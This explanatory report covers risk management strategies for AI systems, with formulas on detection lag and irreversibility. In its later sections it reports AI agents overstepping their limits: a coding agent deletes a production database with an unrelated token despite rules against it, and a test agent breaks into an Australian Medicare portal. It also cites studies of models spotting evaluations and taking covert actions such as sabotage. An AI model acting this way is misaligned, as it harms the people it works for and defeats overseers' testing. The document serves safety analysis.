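# Risk management strategies for AI systems: avoidance, redundancy, graceful degradation, transfer and insurance

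## The strategies and how they are classified

Risk management means working out what could go wrong in an activity, judging how likely and how harmful it would be, and deciding what to do about it. Airlines, chemical plants, banks and hospitals differ widely in their detailed measures, but the same general strategies recur: declining the risky activity, duplicating the parts that may fail, letting the system fail in steps, responding fast when something breaks, or having someone else bear the loss. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review of general-purpose AI, holds that such strategies can also be used for AI, and names safety and reliability engineering as particularly relevant. How well each strategy works for AI depends on what it assumes about failures.

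### Risk and uncertainty

A hazard is a source of possible harm. A tank of chlorine is a hazard, and so is a language model with permission to delete files. Risk adds how often the harm occurs and how bad it is. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the standard formula:

$$R = \sum_{i \in W} f_i c_i$$

Here $W$ is the list of possible adverse events, $f_i$ is the estimated frequency of event $i$ per year, and $c_i$ is its consequence each time it happens. Suppose an AI bookkeeping assistant misposts 200 invoices a year at a cost of $50 each, and wipes a ledger once every twenty years at a cost of $2 million. The invoices contribute $10,000 a year to the risk and the ledger wipe contributes $100,000, so most of the risk comes from an event that does not happen in most years.

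The formula requires a complete list of events and a frequency for each. Decision theorists speak of uncertainty when either is missing. Hansson (2006) writes in *Safe Design* that a bet at the roulette table is a decision under risk, while a choice between two dinner parties is a decision under uncertainty. His definition of uncertainty also covers outcomes that nobody has thought of. He adds that hardly any decision outside textbook cases with dice and coins comes with known probabilities. Treating a real decision as one under risk is therefore a choice to simplify it.

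AI systems are well towards the uncertain end. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons: specialists have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, laboratory results may differ from behaviour in real use, developers may not disclose how they measured risk, and some systems are opaque. The chapter also cautions that failure to measure a risk does not show whether it is high or low.

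*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty (the kind that better knowledge could in principle remove) about outcomes severe enough to count as harm. Ordinary machine learning addresses only risk. Training minimises the average error over a set of examples, which reduces risk only where those examples resemble what the system will meet later.

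### The standard list of responses

Management handbooks usually list four responses to a risk: avoid it, reduce it, transfer or share it, or retain it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the same four for AI, calling them avoiding, mitigating, transferring and accepting.

Avoidance means not building a system, not deploying it, withdrawing it, or excluding a use, so that the risk does not arise. Reduction makes the harm less frequent or less severe. Risk transfer makes another party, such as an insurer, bear the financial consequences of a loss, but it does not move the harm itself. Retention means bearing a risk oneself, by decision or by default. Retention by default is common because somebody still bears the risk that remains after the other measures, called the residual risk. NIST points out that this risk directly affects end users and other people, who may have had no part in the decision.

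The list suits a manager deciding what to do about an exposure. It is less useful to an engineer, because nearly everything engineers do about safety falls under "reduce". A spare server, an emergency stop and a night-shift response team are all in that category, though they depend on very different things.

### Sorting by whether anyone must notice

For AI, a more useful classification sorts the strategies into three classes by whether someone or something must notice a failure before the strategy works.

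A proactive strategy removes or reduces exposure before a failure can happen. Avoidance is the main example, because a system that nobody runs cannot fail in use.

A non-reactive strategy is built into the system and limits harm just by being there. Redundancy is often non-reactive. Designers provide more than one component or check for a function, so that one failure does not disable it. The main weakness of redundancy is common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once from a shared cause, such as the same underlying model. Graceful degradation can also be non-reactive. The system loses functions in controlled steps, keeping the most important ones longest, and often ends in a safe state, where it can stop or wait without causing harm.

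Reactive strategies, such as monitoring, containment, incident response and repair, take effect after a failure and depend on someone discovering it. They become less useful the longer discovery takes, and are of little use if the harm is already irreversible.

This classification is provisional, and other authors divide the strategies differently. It most resembles the distinction engineers make between passive and active safeguards. *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (Leveson, 2006), a set of MIT lecture notes, defines passive safeguards as those that maintain safety by their presence, and active safeguards as those that require someone or something to detect a hazard and correct it. Examples of passive safeguards include air brakes, which are held off by air pressure and so engage if a line breaks, and railway semaphores that drop to "stop" if the cable snaps. Active safeguards depend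 on machinery for detection and recovery, which is less reliable than the physical principles behind passive ones. However, passive safeguards restrict the designer more, and sometimes nobody can find a feasible version.

Project managers and engineers use "active" and "passive" differently. In *Risk management strategies*, a guide from the project managers' association IAPM, "active" risk management means addressing causes, and it includes avoidance and reduction. An engineer would call some of those measures passive. The terms "reactive" and "non-reactive" are less likely to cause this confusion.

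### Two other classifications

In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and divided them into four categories. Varshney and Alemzadeh give examples of each category and apply it to machine learning.

Inherently safe design excludes a hazard instead of controlling it. The standard example is an airship built without hydrogen, as opposed to one with equipment to stop the hydrogen from igniting. For machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh propose using models that people can interpret and excluding input features with no causal link to the outcome. Adding an explanation to an opaque model afterwards does not count, because the explanation is not the rule that determines the model's output.

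Safety reserves make a thing stronger than its expected load requires. A safety factor is the ratio between the load a structure can bear and the load its designers planned for, and a safety margin is the difference between the two. In the machine-learning version, $\theta$ stands for what the designer does not know, such as how future cases will differ from the training examples. $R(h,\theta)$ is the risk of model $h$ when $\theta$ holds, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the risk of the best model the designer could have chosen knowing $\theta$. The designer picks $h$ to keep either the ratio $R(h,\theta)/R^*(\theta)$ or the difference $R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)$ small in the worst case.

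Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it fails at its intended job, as with fuses, boiler safety valves and the dead man's switch on a train. Procedural safeguards, the last category, are measures outside the core design, such as audits, training and posted warnings.

The two schemes agree on inherently safe design, which is proactive, and safety reserves, which are non-reactive. Safe fail measures fall into more than one category because only some depend on detecting a problem. A fuse works without anyone noticing a fault, but the machine-learning counterpart that Varshney and Alemzadeh describe, the reject option, works only if the model detects that its prediction is unreliable. The model then gives no answer and typically passes the case to a person. The usual signal is that a case lies close to the boundary between two possible answers. Where training examples are scarce, that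 boundary depends on the model's built-in assumptions and distance from it is a poor guide to reliability, so a model can assign high confidence to a prediction it has little basis for. Varshney and Alemzadeh would therefore always send cases with rare combinations of features to a person. Procedural safeguards also fall into more than one category, since training people works before a failure, while an audit helps only if it finds a problem. Insurance has no natural place in a scheme meant to make systems safer, because a payment does not do that.

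These categories vary, even within Hansson's own work. His 2006 list also had four practices, but it included negative feedback (mechanisms by which a device shuts itself down) and multiple independent barriers instead of safe fail and procedural safeguards.

The second classification is much larger and now holds more than 110 strategies. Gutfraind (2023), in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, started from interviews with experts in counter-terrorism and in electrical engineering, two groups that used remarkably similar strategies. He then searched articles and monographs from fields including military science, project management and biology, and added examples from his own work. He included a strategy only if it differed from those already collected, and he looked for a second use of it in another field, preferably a distant one. Once he had about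 60, he compared them and drew up categories, which he revised several times.

| Category | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 42 | Event tree analysis, which traces what could follow from a first fault |
| Structural | 39 | A sacrificial part that breaks to spare a critical one |
| Adversarial | 11 | Misdirection of an attacker |
| Reactive | 10 | A standing incident response unit |
| Multi-stage | 9 | Prototypes that teach the designer about the risk |
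| Harnessing good outcomes | 8 | Buying an option on an uncertain gain |

The counts add up to 119 because a strategy can belong to more than one category. They don't show how well the strategies work. Gutfraind aimed to collect a large and varied set of examples, not a complete one, and he did not measure how much any strategy reduces risk.

His distinction between structural and reactive strategies is close to the one used here. Structural strategies tend to be "passive and ever-present", he writes, while reactive ones involve fast and powerful activity around the time of the event. He adds that reactive measures appear mostly in larger or more complex systems, where they are built on structural ones. But he classifies a strategy by whether it changes the design of the system at risk, which leads to different classifications in some awkward cases.

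### Cases on the border

A standby backup is called redundancy, but it works as a response to failure. Leveson separates standby spares from devices that run concurrently and vote. If three devices run and the majority decides, one wrong output is outvoted two to one and nobody has to know that anything has failed, so voting copies are non-reactive. A standby spare is reactive because it does nothing until someone discovers the fault and switches over. Automating the switch does not change this, since a sensor can also miss a failure.

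A fuse responds to a dangerous current without a separate detector, because the current itself melts the wire. One can test whether a protection depends on a detector by imagining the detector broken and asking whether the protection would still work.

The same check applies to fallback modes. A system may drop to partial function, hold still, shut down completely or hand over to manual control, and Leveson says designers must determine the conditions that trigger each state. A mode that depends on an alarm is reactive, however gracefully the system degrades afterwards. Leveson concludes that if designers cannot arrange for a system to fail or move passively into a safe state, the hazard detectors must be ultra-reliable. She also recommends starting in the safe state and requiring a deliberate change to leave it. An AI agent that loses its write access when a monitor flags it has reactive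 protection. If the agent can only read until a person grants write access for one step, the protection is on by default and does not need a monitor to activate it.

Insurance is the hardest strategy to classify, because a firm buys it before a loss and the insurer pays after one. Gutfraind and Bier classify contracts that indemnify against losses as structural, along with designs that fail safely or degrade gracefully, which fits when the insurance is bought. Under the classification used here, insurance is reactive because the insurer pays only after someone has discovered a loss and claimed for it, so a failure that stays hidden produces no claim.

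### Acting without probabilities

These strategies appeal partly because people can use them without a forecast. Hansson's account of safety factors explains why. Engineers intend safety factors to compensate for higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theory of how a structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Probability distributions can often describe the loads and materials. The other three are errors in the theory or its application, and it is difficult to see how a calculation could include a correction for its own possible errors.

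Hansson illustrates the point with the *Titanic*, which had sixteen watertight compartments, could float with four of them flooded, and carried lifeboats for about half the people on board. Suppose a builder presents a convincing design for an unsinkable ship, and an analysis puts the cost of lifeboats at over $1 billion per life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer would still fit the lifeboats, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

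Gutfraind and Bier make a similar case for systems built on large language models, where the hazards are new and attackers adapt. Their evidence is modest and includes a project to reduce false statements from a deployed system. A review of the catalogue for that project judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and not previously considered there, while the team had already considered or used another 31%. The review did not measure whether the strategies reduced errors.

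An obvious objection is that without numbers, nobody can tell how much of each strategy to use. Hansson's argument for lifeboats, that any calculation may be wrong, would also justify a second set and a third. Gutfraind partly answers this by proposing to measure something close to the risk when the risk itself can't be measured. For example, the designer of an uncrewed spacecraft may not know how far shielding lowers the chance of losing the mission to a solar flare, but can measure how much radiation the shield blocks. The designer can then compare designs on cargo volume and shielding, and discard any that another design beats on both.

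That narrows the options, but someone still has to decide how much cargo space a given amount of shielding is worth, and the substitute measure has to track the real danger. The second condition is harder to meet for AI, where NIST warns that risk measurements can be oversimplified or gamed. Adding more of every safeguard isn't a safe way to avoid the choice. Gutfraind and Bier concede that overlapping safety systems add cost and complexity and can introduce new modes of failure, as at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They also concede that once data accumulate, probabilistic methods may reduce risk at lower cost.

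## Failures that are hard to detect or to reverse

People can collect data only on failures they notice, and the lessons come too late to save whatever the first failure destroyed. Detectability is how likely someone is to notice a failure, and how soon, given the checks in place. Reversibility is whether later action can restore what the failure changed.

The two properties are separate, and AI systems can fail in all four combinations.

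| | Someone can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticed quickly** | A coding assistant breaks a program, and the programmer restores the previous version | An agent emails a confidential file to the wrong client, and the sender sees the mistake a minute later |
| **Noticed late or never** | A bookkeeping assistant misfiles expenses for a year, and an accountant can still correct each entry | A screening tool misses a tumour, which doctors find only when treatment can no longer cure it |

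A fast response works well for the broken program but does little about the emailed file once the client has read it. The misfiled expenses need better checking. For the missed tumour, the useful measures are those that act before the failure happens or don't depend on an alarm.

How hard a failure is to detect or reverse depends on its surroundings as well as on the failure itself. Deleting a file is reversible only if a copy exists elsewhere. Failures also tend to become irreversible over time, because backup systems overwrite old copies, for example, or a firm may file a tax return based on misfiled expenses. A reversible failure can therefore become irreversible if the detection lag, the time between its start and its discovery, is long.

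### Harm that money can and cannot make good

Correcting a wrong ledger entry undoes the harm completely. When a shop loses a day's trade because its ordering system failed, the loss can't be undone, but a payment can leave the owner about as well off as before. After a death or the exposure of a secret to the public, neither repair nor payment restores what the victim had.

A lost trade and a death both count as irreversible harm, because compensation undoes neither. Money can make up for a lost trade but not for a death, and this matters when a firm transfers its risk, since an insurer can only pay money. Compensation also doesn't reach people who never learn of their loss, such as a job applicant rejected by a faulty screening tool.

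### A formula for the yearly loss

A simple formula shows how much a faster response can achieve:

$$L = N\,(hT + I)$$

$L$ is the expected loss per year, $N$ is the number of failures per year, $h$ is the harm per day while a failure continues, $T$ is the detection lag in days, and $I$ is the irreversible harm each failure does however soon someone notices it.

Suppose a firm has two failures a year, each costing $10,000 a day until it is discovered, plus $200,000 in irreversible harm. If discovery takes 30 days, the yearly loss is 2 × ($300,000 + $200,000), or $1,000,000. If it takes one day, the loss falls to $420,000. Of that, $400,000 is irreversible harm, which better detection cannot reduce.

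| Change | Yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Starting point | $1,000,000 |
| Lag cut from 30 days to 1 | $420,000 |
| One failure a year instead of two | $500,000 |
| Irreversible harm per failure halved | $800,000 |
| Lag of 1 day and one failure a year | $210,000 |

Combining strategies saves less than the sum of their separate savings. Faster detection alone saves $580,000 and preventing one failure alone saves $500,000, but doing both saves $790,000, because preventing a failure saves less if it would have been caught within a day. Faster detection also changes the firm's priorities. At a lag of 30 days, halving the irreversible harm saves the least of the three measures. At a lag of one day, it saves $200,000 of the remaining $420,000, nearly as much as preventing a failure. Large irreversible harm is also a reason to delay deployment while there is still something to learn.

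The average lag a firm records can be far below the true average. Suppose the firm notices nine failures in ten within a day, and the tenth runs unnoticed for a year. The average lag is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 365, or 37.4 days, and the expected loss is about $1,150,000 a year, more than at the start. The average calculated from the firm's incident log would be one day, because the log contains only failures that somebody discovered.

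The formula also treats harm as ending when a failure is discovered, although the person who discovers it may be unable to stop it. It keeps $I$ fixed, although irreversible harm often grows as chances to repair the damage expire. Finally, it puts a dollar value on every kind of harm. This is reasonable for lost trade, but for deaths someone has to choose a stand-in figure, and that choice can change the ranking of the strategies.

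### What a clean record shows

A firm that has seen no failures in testing still needs a value for $N$. The rule of three gives an upper limit. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

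After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a run of 3,000 trials would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but a rate of 0.1% would still mean ten failures a day in a system that handles 10,000 tasks a day.

All this assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only a fraction $d$ of them, the chance of a visible failure in each trial is $dp$ and the ceiling rises to $3/(dn)$. When the tester notices only one failure in ten, 3,000 clean trials support a ceiling of about 1%, or 100 failures a day in the same system. Restoring the 0.1% ceiling would take 30,000 clean trials.

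Testers rarely know $d$, the share of failures that reviewers catch. They can estimate it by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. It is also doubtful that the trials are independent. Running thirty prompts a hundred times each gives 3,000 trials, but little evidence about how the system would handle a thirty-first prompt. If $d$ is zero for some type of failure, no number of clean trials can put an upper limit on how often that failure occurs.

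### Why AI failures can be silent

When a conventional program fails, it often crashes or returns an error message, but a language model that gets something wrong usually still returns fluent text in the requested format. An invented court case looks like a real one, so the reader has to look it up to tell the difference, which takes some of the time the system was meant to save.

In many uses of AI, no correct answer is available to check the system's output against when it is produced. A lender that uses a model to assess loan applications learns only months or years later which borrowers default. It never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so it cannot identify wrongful refusals from its records.

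Inputs also change after deployment and may stop resembling the training examples. When a hospital buys a different scanner or fraudsters change their methods, a model's accuracy can fall while its outputs look the same as before and arrive just as fast. To detect the drop, someone has to compare the outputs with the correct answers, which often aren't known yet.

The last reason is that models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked them which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents doing tasks than on chats.

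A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or sabotaging a task, and the rate of these actions across their test scenarios fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

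Both papers study models from 2025, and neither gives a rate for any particular deployment. Their results still affect how to interpret the rule of three, because the fraction $d$ has to account for failures that would occur in real use but not in a test, as well as failures that occur in the test but that reviewers miss. Running more trials that are just as recognisable as tests does not change $d$.

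### PocketOS: seen at once, recovered three days later

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. A coding agent deleted its production (live) database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes. It ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

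To do so, the agent used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. In nine seconds, one command deleted the volume and the backups stored in it. Both Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive actions.

Crane noticed the deletion almost immediately and alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but this did not undo it. The latest backup he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

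Railway later recovered the data, but Crane had already published his account, and some later versions omit the recovery. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), which uses the case to show that cyber policies assume an intruder, describes the backups as lost. Crane posted news of the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says that the customer has all its data back. He explains that Railway keeps off-site backups against disasters such as a data-centre failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's command, he says, had made backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

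The deletion turned out to be reversible, but for about three days Crane could not know this. He had to act as though the data were gone, and the lost weekend could not be recovered. A firm planning for data loss should therefore ask whether a usable copy exists and how soon anyone can confirm that it does.

The two accounts differ over whether the token's permissions could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. Crane also presents the agent's explanation, which lists the rules it had broken, as a confession. The explanation is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model asked to explain an error will produce a plausible answer whether or not it matches what happened.

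Railway's main fix was to make deletions through its programming interface (the route the agent took) wait 48 hours before becoming final, as deletions through its dashboard already did. Interface deletions had previously run immediately. Crane reacted within ten minutes, so the delay would have left enough time to cancel the deletion. The delay moves the loss from a deletion out of $I$ and makes it depend on $T$, so it helps only those who notice within 48 hours.

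### Medicare: 54 days before the developer knew

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model as an agent and had asked it to research medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through its public page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

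| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
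| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

The detection lag in this case differed by party. OpenAI knew of the failure within 54 days, but staff at Services Australia, which alone could fix the server, first read about it on day 84. The agent's visit was short, but the weakness it had used was still there when the agency tested for it on day 88, so other intruders could have used it all that time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

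OpenAI discovered the June Medicare breach by searching its records, not through an alarm. It began looking for other misconduct after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and the search covered billions of agent runs. Without the more conspicuous July incident, the Medicare breach might have stayed unknown for much longer. The government's systems had also missed it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. By then OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes of records, at more than US$500,000 a day, and had informed over 100 organisations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)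 adds that the review goes back to November 2025.

The agency can repair the server, and the responsible minister has asked it to move the data to a better-protected site, but nobody can undo the disclosure of files that an outsider has already read. The harm was still small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* lists aggregate health statistics and internal file names among what the agent saw, and quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Detection did not limit the harm, and the search that found the breach would probably have started no earlier if the portal had held patient records.

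Much of the public evidence about what the agent did comes from OpenAI's own review. The Australian government also commissioned a rapid review. Bot Mutiny, a blog relaying the Guardian's reporting on this point, says in *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) that the government has published only the recommendations, not the findings. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to consider making AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents within a fixed time. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that reporting had been voluntary, that the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a duty to report.

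OpenAI says it now detects such failures much sooner. Kwon told the hearing that the company monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet contact. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), he said this allowed OpenAI to notify the New South Wales government of another improper access within 48 hours. If so, that is a large improvement on 83 days, but one case that the alarm caught does not show how many it misses.

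## Avoidance: not building, not deploying, or excluding a use

Avoidance removes exposure to a risk, so it doesn't depend on an alarm that may miss some failures. It can apply to a whole system or to a single use.

Delay, restriction and substitution leave different risks behind, though they look similar. For example, a firm may be deciding whether to let an AI bookkeeping assistant write to its ledger. If the firm rules this out, it avoids the risk to the ledger. If it waits six months for more test results, it delays the risk, and the wait helps only if the firm learns something in that time. If it lets the assistant write but has an accountant approve each entry, it restricts the use and depends on the accountant to spot errors. If it gives the job to a conventional program with fixed rules, it replaces the AI's risks with the program's.

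An exclusion works only if something enforces it. At PocketOS, written rules prohibited the deletion but did not block it. Keeping the access token out of the agent's reach would have prevented the deletion.

Withdrawing an AI system avoids further risk from the day it takes effect, but the decision may come too late. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to make an explicit go/no-go decision before each major stage of development or deployment. They quote NIST's recommendation to stop safely when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present. A developer can respond to severe harm only after someone notices it. It can stop over a catastrophic risk before any failure, but it then has to judge an event that has never happened.

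### The argument for avoidance

The case for avoiding some uses of AI altogether has four premises:

1. Some AI failures do irreversible harm before anyone notices them.
2. Every other strategy needs someone to notice the failure in time, or needs the harm to be repairable.
3. Where neither holds, only avoidance reduces the harm.
4. The harm avoided is worth more than the benefit given up.

If all four are true of a use, the firm should not put the system to that use.

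It is hard to dispute that such failures exist, since a screening tool can miss a tumour. But the claim about the other strategies is too strong, because voting copies and read-only access need neither timely notice nor repairable harm. Voting depends on the copies not all making the same mistake, and read-only access depends on the designer having foreseen which actions to block. The argument is easier to defend if it covers only failures that nobody would notice in time, nobody could undo and no built-in limit would contain. This smaller class includes flaws that every copy of a model shares.

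A firm also has to recognise these failures before they happen. It can often tell from the action itself whether the result would be irreversible, as with sending a message, publishing a document or deleting the only copy of a file. The firm can therefore list the irreversible actions a system can take, even when nobody can estimate how often the system fails. It is harder to judge in advance whether a failure would be detected, although planting known errors gives a rough idea.

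Most of the disagreement is about whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

### Lost benefits and the risks of the alternative

A hospital that rejects a screening tool still has to look for tumours. Suppose that among 1,000 patients with cancer, doctors working alone miss 30 and doctors using the tool miss 20. Rejecting the tool then leads to ten more missed cancers, which are as hidden and irreversible as the failures the hospital wanted to avoid. They are also easy to overlook, because nobody files an incident report about a tool the hospital didn't buy.

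This is a good objection when someone has measured both error rates, but for a new system usually nobody has. Averages can also hide how the errors are distributed. Doctors tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a flaw in one widely used model can affect the same kind of patient in every hospital at once. Avoidance is therefore easiest to defend when the AI system is untested and the existing method works tolerably well.

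For *Approaching Emergent Risks*, a study of British finance, McGee (2024) interviewed one person at each of nine financial firms between June and August 2023. One of the firms, an asset manager, used no AI and had chosen to keep its existing models because they were transparent and effective. The firm understood these models, though they could still be wrong.

The other eight firms used AI but avoided certain uses. They introduced it gradually, mostly in low-risk tasks, and were reluctant to run autonomous systems or let outputs affect clients without human oversight. A director at a financial planning firm described "putting none of this straight into the client domain". McGee attributes much of this caution to regulation, because financial firms face strict rules on accountability, which a fully autonomous system would compromise.

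The uses that remained depended on people catching errors, and four of the nine interviewees pointed out that a convincing wrong output can fool the person checking it. Four also argued that firms need better plans for reacting to AI risks because these are hard to foresee, though such plans help only when somebody notices the failure. The study is small, none of the interviewees worked in a risk team, and McGee did not measure whether avoidance reduced losses. The interviews took place three years before the agent incidents of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what financial firms avoid now.

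### The value of waiting

Avoidance can be temporary. Two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that waiting has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and later information might change which choice is best. Arrow and Fisher considered building on natural land, which a developer can postpone but cannot reverse.

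Suppose an AI system would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and has a 20% chance of containing a flaw. The flaw does a single irreversible harm of 100 once the system is in use, and withdrawing the system recovers nothing. Deploying now is worth

$$10 + 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = 0$$

If the firm instead waits one period and learns for certain whether the flaw exists, it loses the first period's benefit but deploys only a sound system:

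$$0.8 \times 10 = 8$$

Now suppose the flaw costs 15 in each period the system runs, and the firm can withdraw the system after the first period. Deploying now brings 10 for certain, an 80% chance of another 10, and a 20% chance of losing 15:

$$10 + 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 15 = 15$$

Waiting is still worth 8, so the firm should deploy and watch for the flaw.

| | Deploy now | Wait and learn | Wait and learn nothing |
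|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm of 100 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Harm of 15 a period, system can be withdrawn | 15 | 8 | 7 |

The last column shows what happens if only deployment can reveal the flaw. A firm that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. With an irreversible harm of 100, deploying would then be worth 10 − 20, or −10, so the firm never deploys and ends up with nothing. With the smaller harm, it loses a period. Waiting gains nothing in either case. A delay is therefore worthwhile only if the firm can say what it expects to learn, and how.

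An ordinary cost-benefit test can miss the value of waiting. If the irreversible harm is 80 instead of 100, deploying now passes the test with a value of 4, but waiting to learn is still worth 8. In this example, waiting is better whenever the irreversible harm exceeds 60.

The result also assumes a perfect test. If testing catches only a fraction $q$ of flaws, some flawed systems pass, and the value of waiting and then deploying after a clean result is

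$$(1 - 0.2q) \times 10 - 0.2(1-q) \times 100 = 18q - 10$$

Waiting is worth 4.4 if the test catches 80% of flaws. If it catches fewer than about 56%, the firm does better not to deploy, even after a clean result. Models that can recognise a test lower the detection rate $q$, and the firm may not know by how much.

A small trial can help when a firm can discover a flaw only by deploying the system. Suppose the firm first serves a tenth of its customers, which gains it 1 but carries a 20% chance of losing 10. If no flaw appears, it deploys fully in the second period and gains 10. The plan's expected value is 1 − 2 + 8, or 7. This works if the harm shrinks with the number of customers and the flaw appears in the smaller group. A trial does not protect against a flaw that does its full damage the first time it appears.

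How long the benefits last also matters. Over ten periods, with a harm of 100, deploying now is worth 80 and waiting one period is worth 72, because the benefits have time to offset the harm. If the harm is 1,000, deploying now is worth −100 and waiting is still worth 72. People who agree on the probability of a flaw can therefore disagree about whether to wait because they have different estimates of the worst possible loss.

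### Rivals who deploy anyway

A firm that waits may see a competitor deploy first. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith says a cautious developer's task is to keep its "capability frontier" (the most powerful systems it has developed or deployed) within its "safety range" (the most powerful systems it can develop or deploy safely). He calls the ability to hold back "capability restraint". In his analogy, explorers enter a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. They have a weak flashlight to find the slime and a heat lamp to melt it, and restraint means waiting until the slime is gone before walking on.

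Carlsmith then points out that several developers are in this position at once. One may be careful while another isn't, and each may take greater risks for fear that the others will gain power or market share.

How far this weakens the case for avoidance depends on who would suffer the harm. If a bookkeeping assistant wipes its users' ledgers, a firm that refuses to sell it protects its own customers whatever its rivals do. But a loss of control over a very powerful system could harm everyone, whichever developer caused it. Suppose, in the two-period example, that a rival is certain to deploy a system that shares any flaw in the firm's own, and that the harm of 100 can happen only once. The firm's deployment then adds nothing to the expected harm, and deploying now is worth 20.

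That calculation assumes the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival is hesitating for the same reason, each firm's readiness to deploy gives the other a reason to deploy. Developers can also influence one another, and Carlsmith mentions sharing research and joining coordination schemes. He discusses a global pause on frontier development as one possible "waystation", a milestone that makes later steps easier. People would still need a plan for using the time, just as a firm gains nothing by waiting unless it learns something.

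### Legal bans

A law can bar every competitor in a market from a use at once. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025. Harneys' *The EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists manipulative systems that cause significant harm, social scoring that leads to unfavourable treatment, and facial recognition databases built by scraping images indiscriminately. It also lists emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety needs. According to Mobile World Live's *EU forges ahead with controversial AI laws*, the Act exempts national security and research and development before a product reaches the market. Article 5 therefore covers sale and use, and a developer may still build and study a system that it could not lawfully sell.

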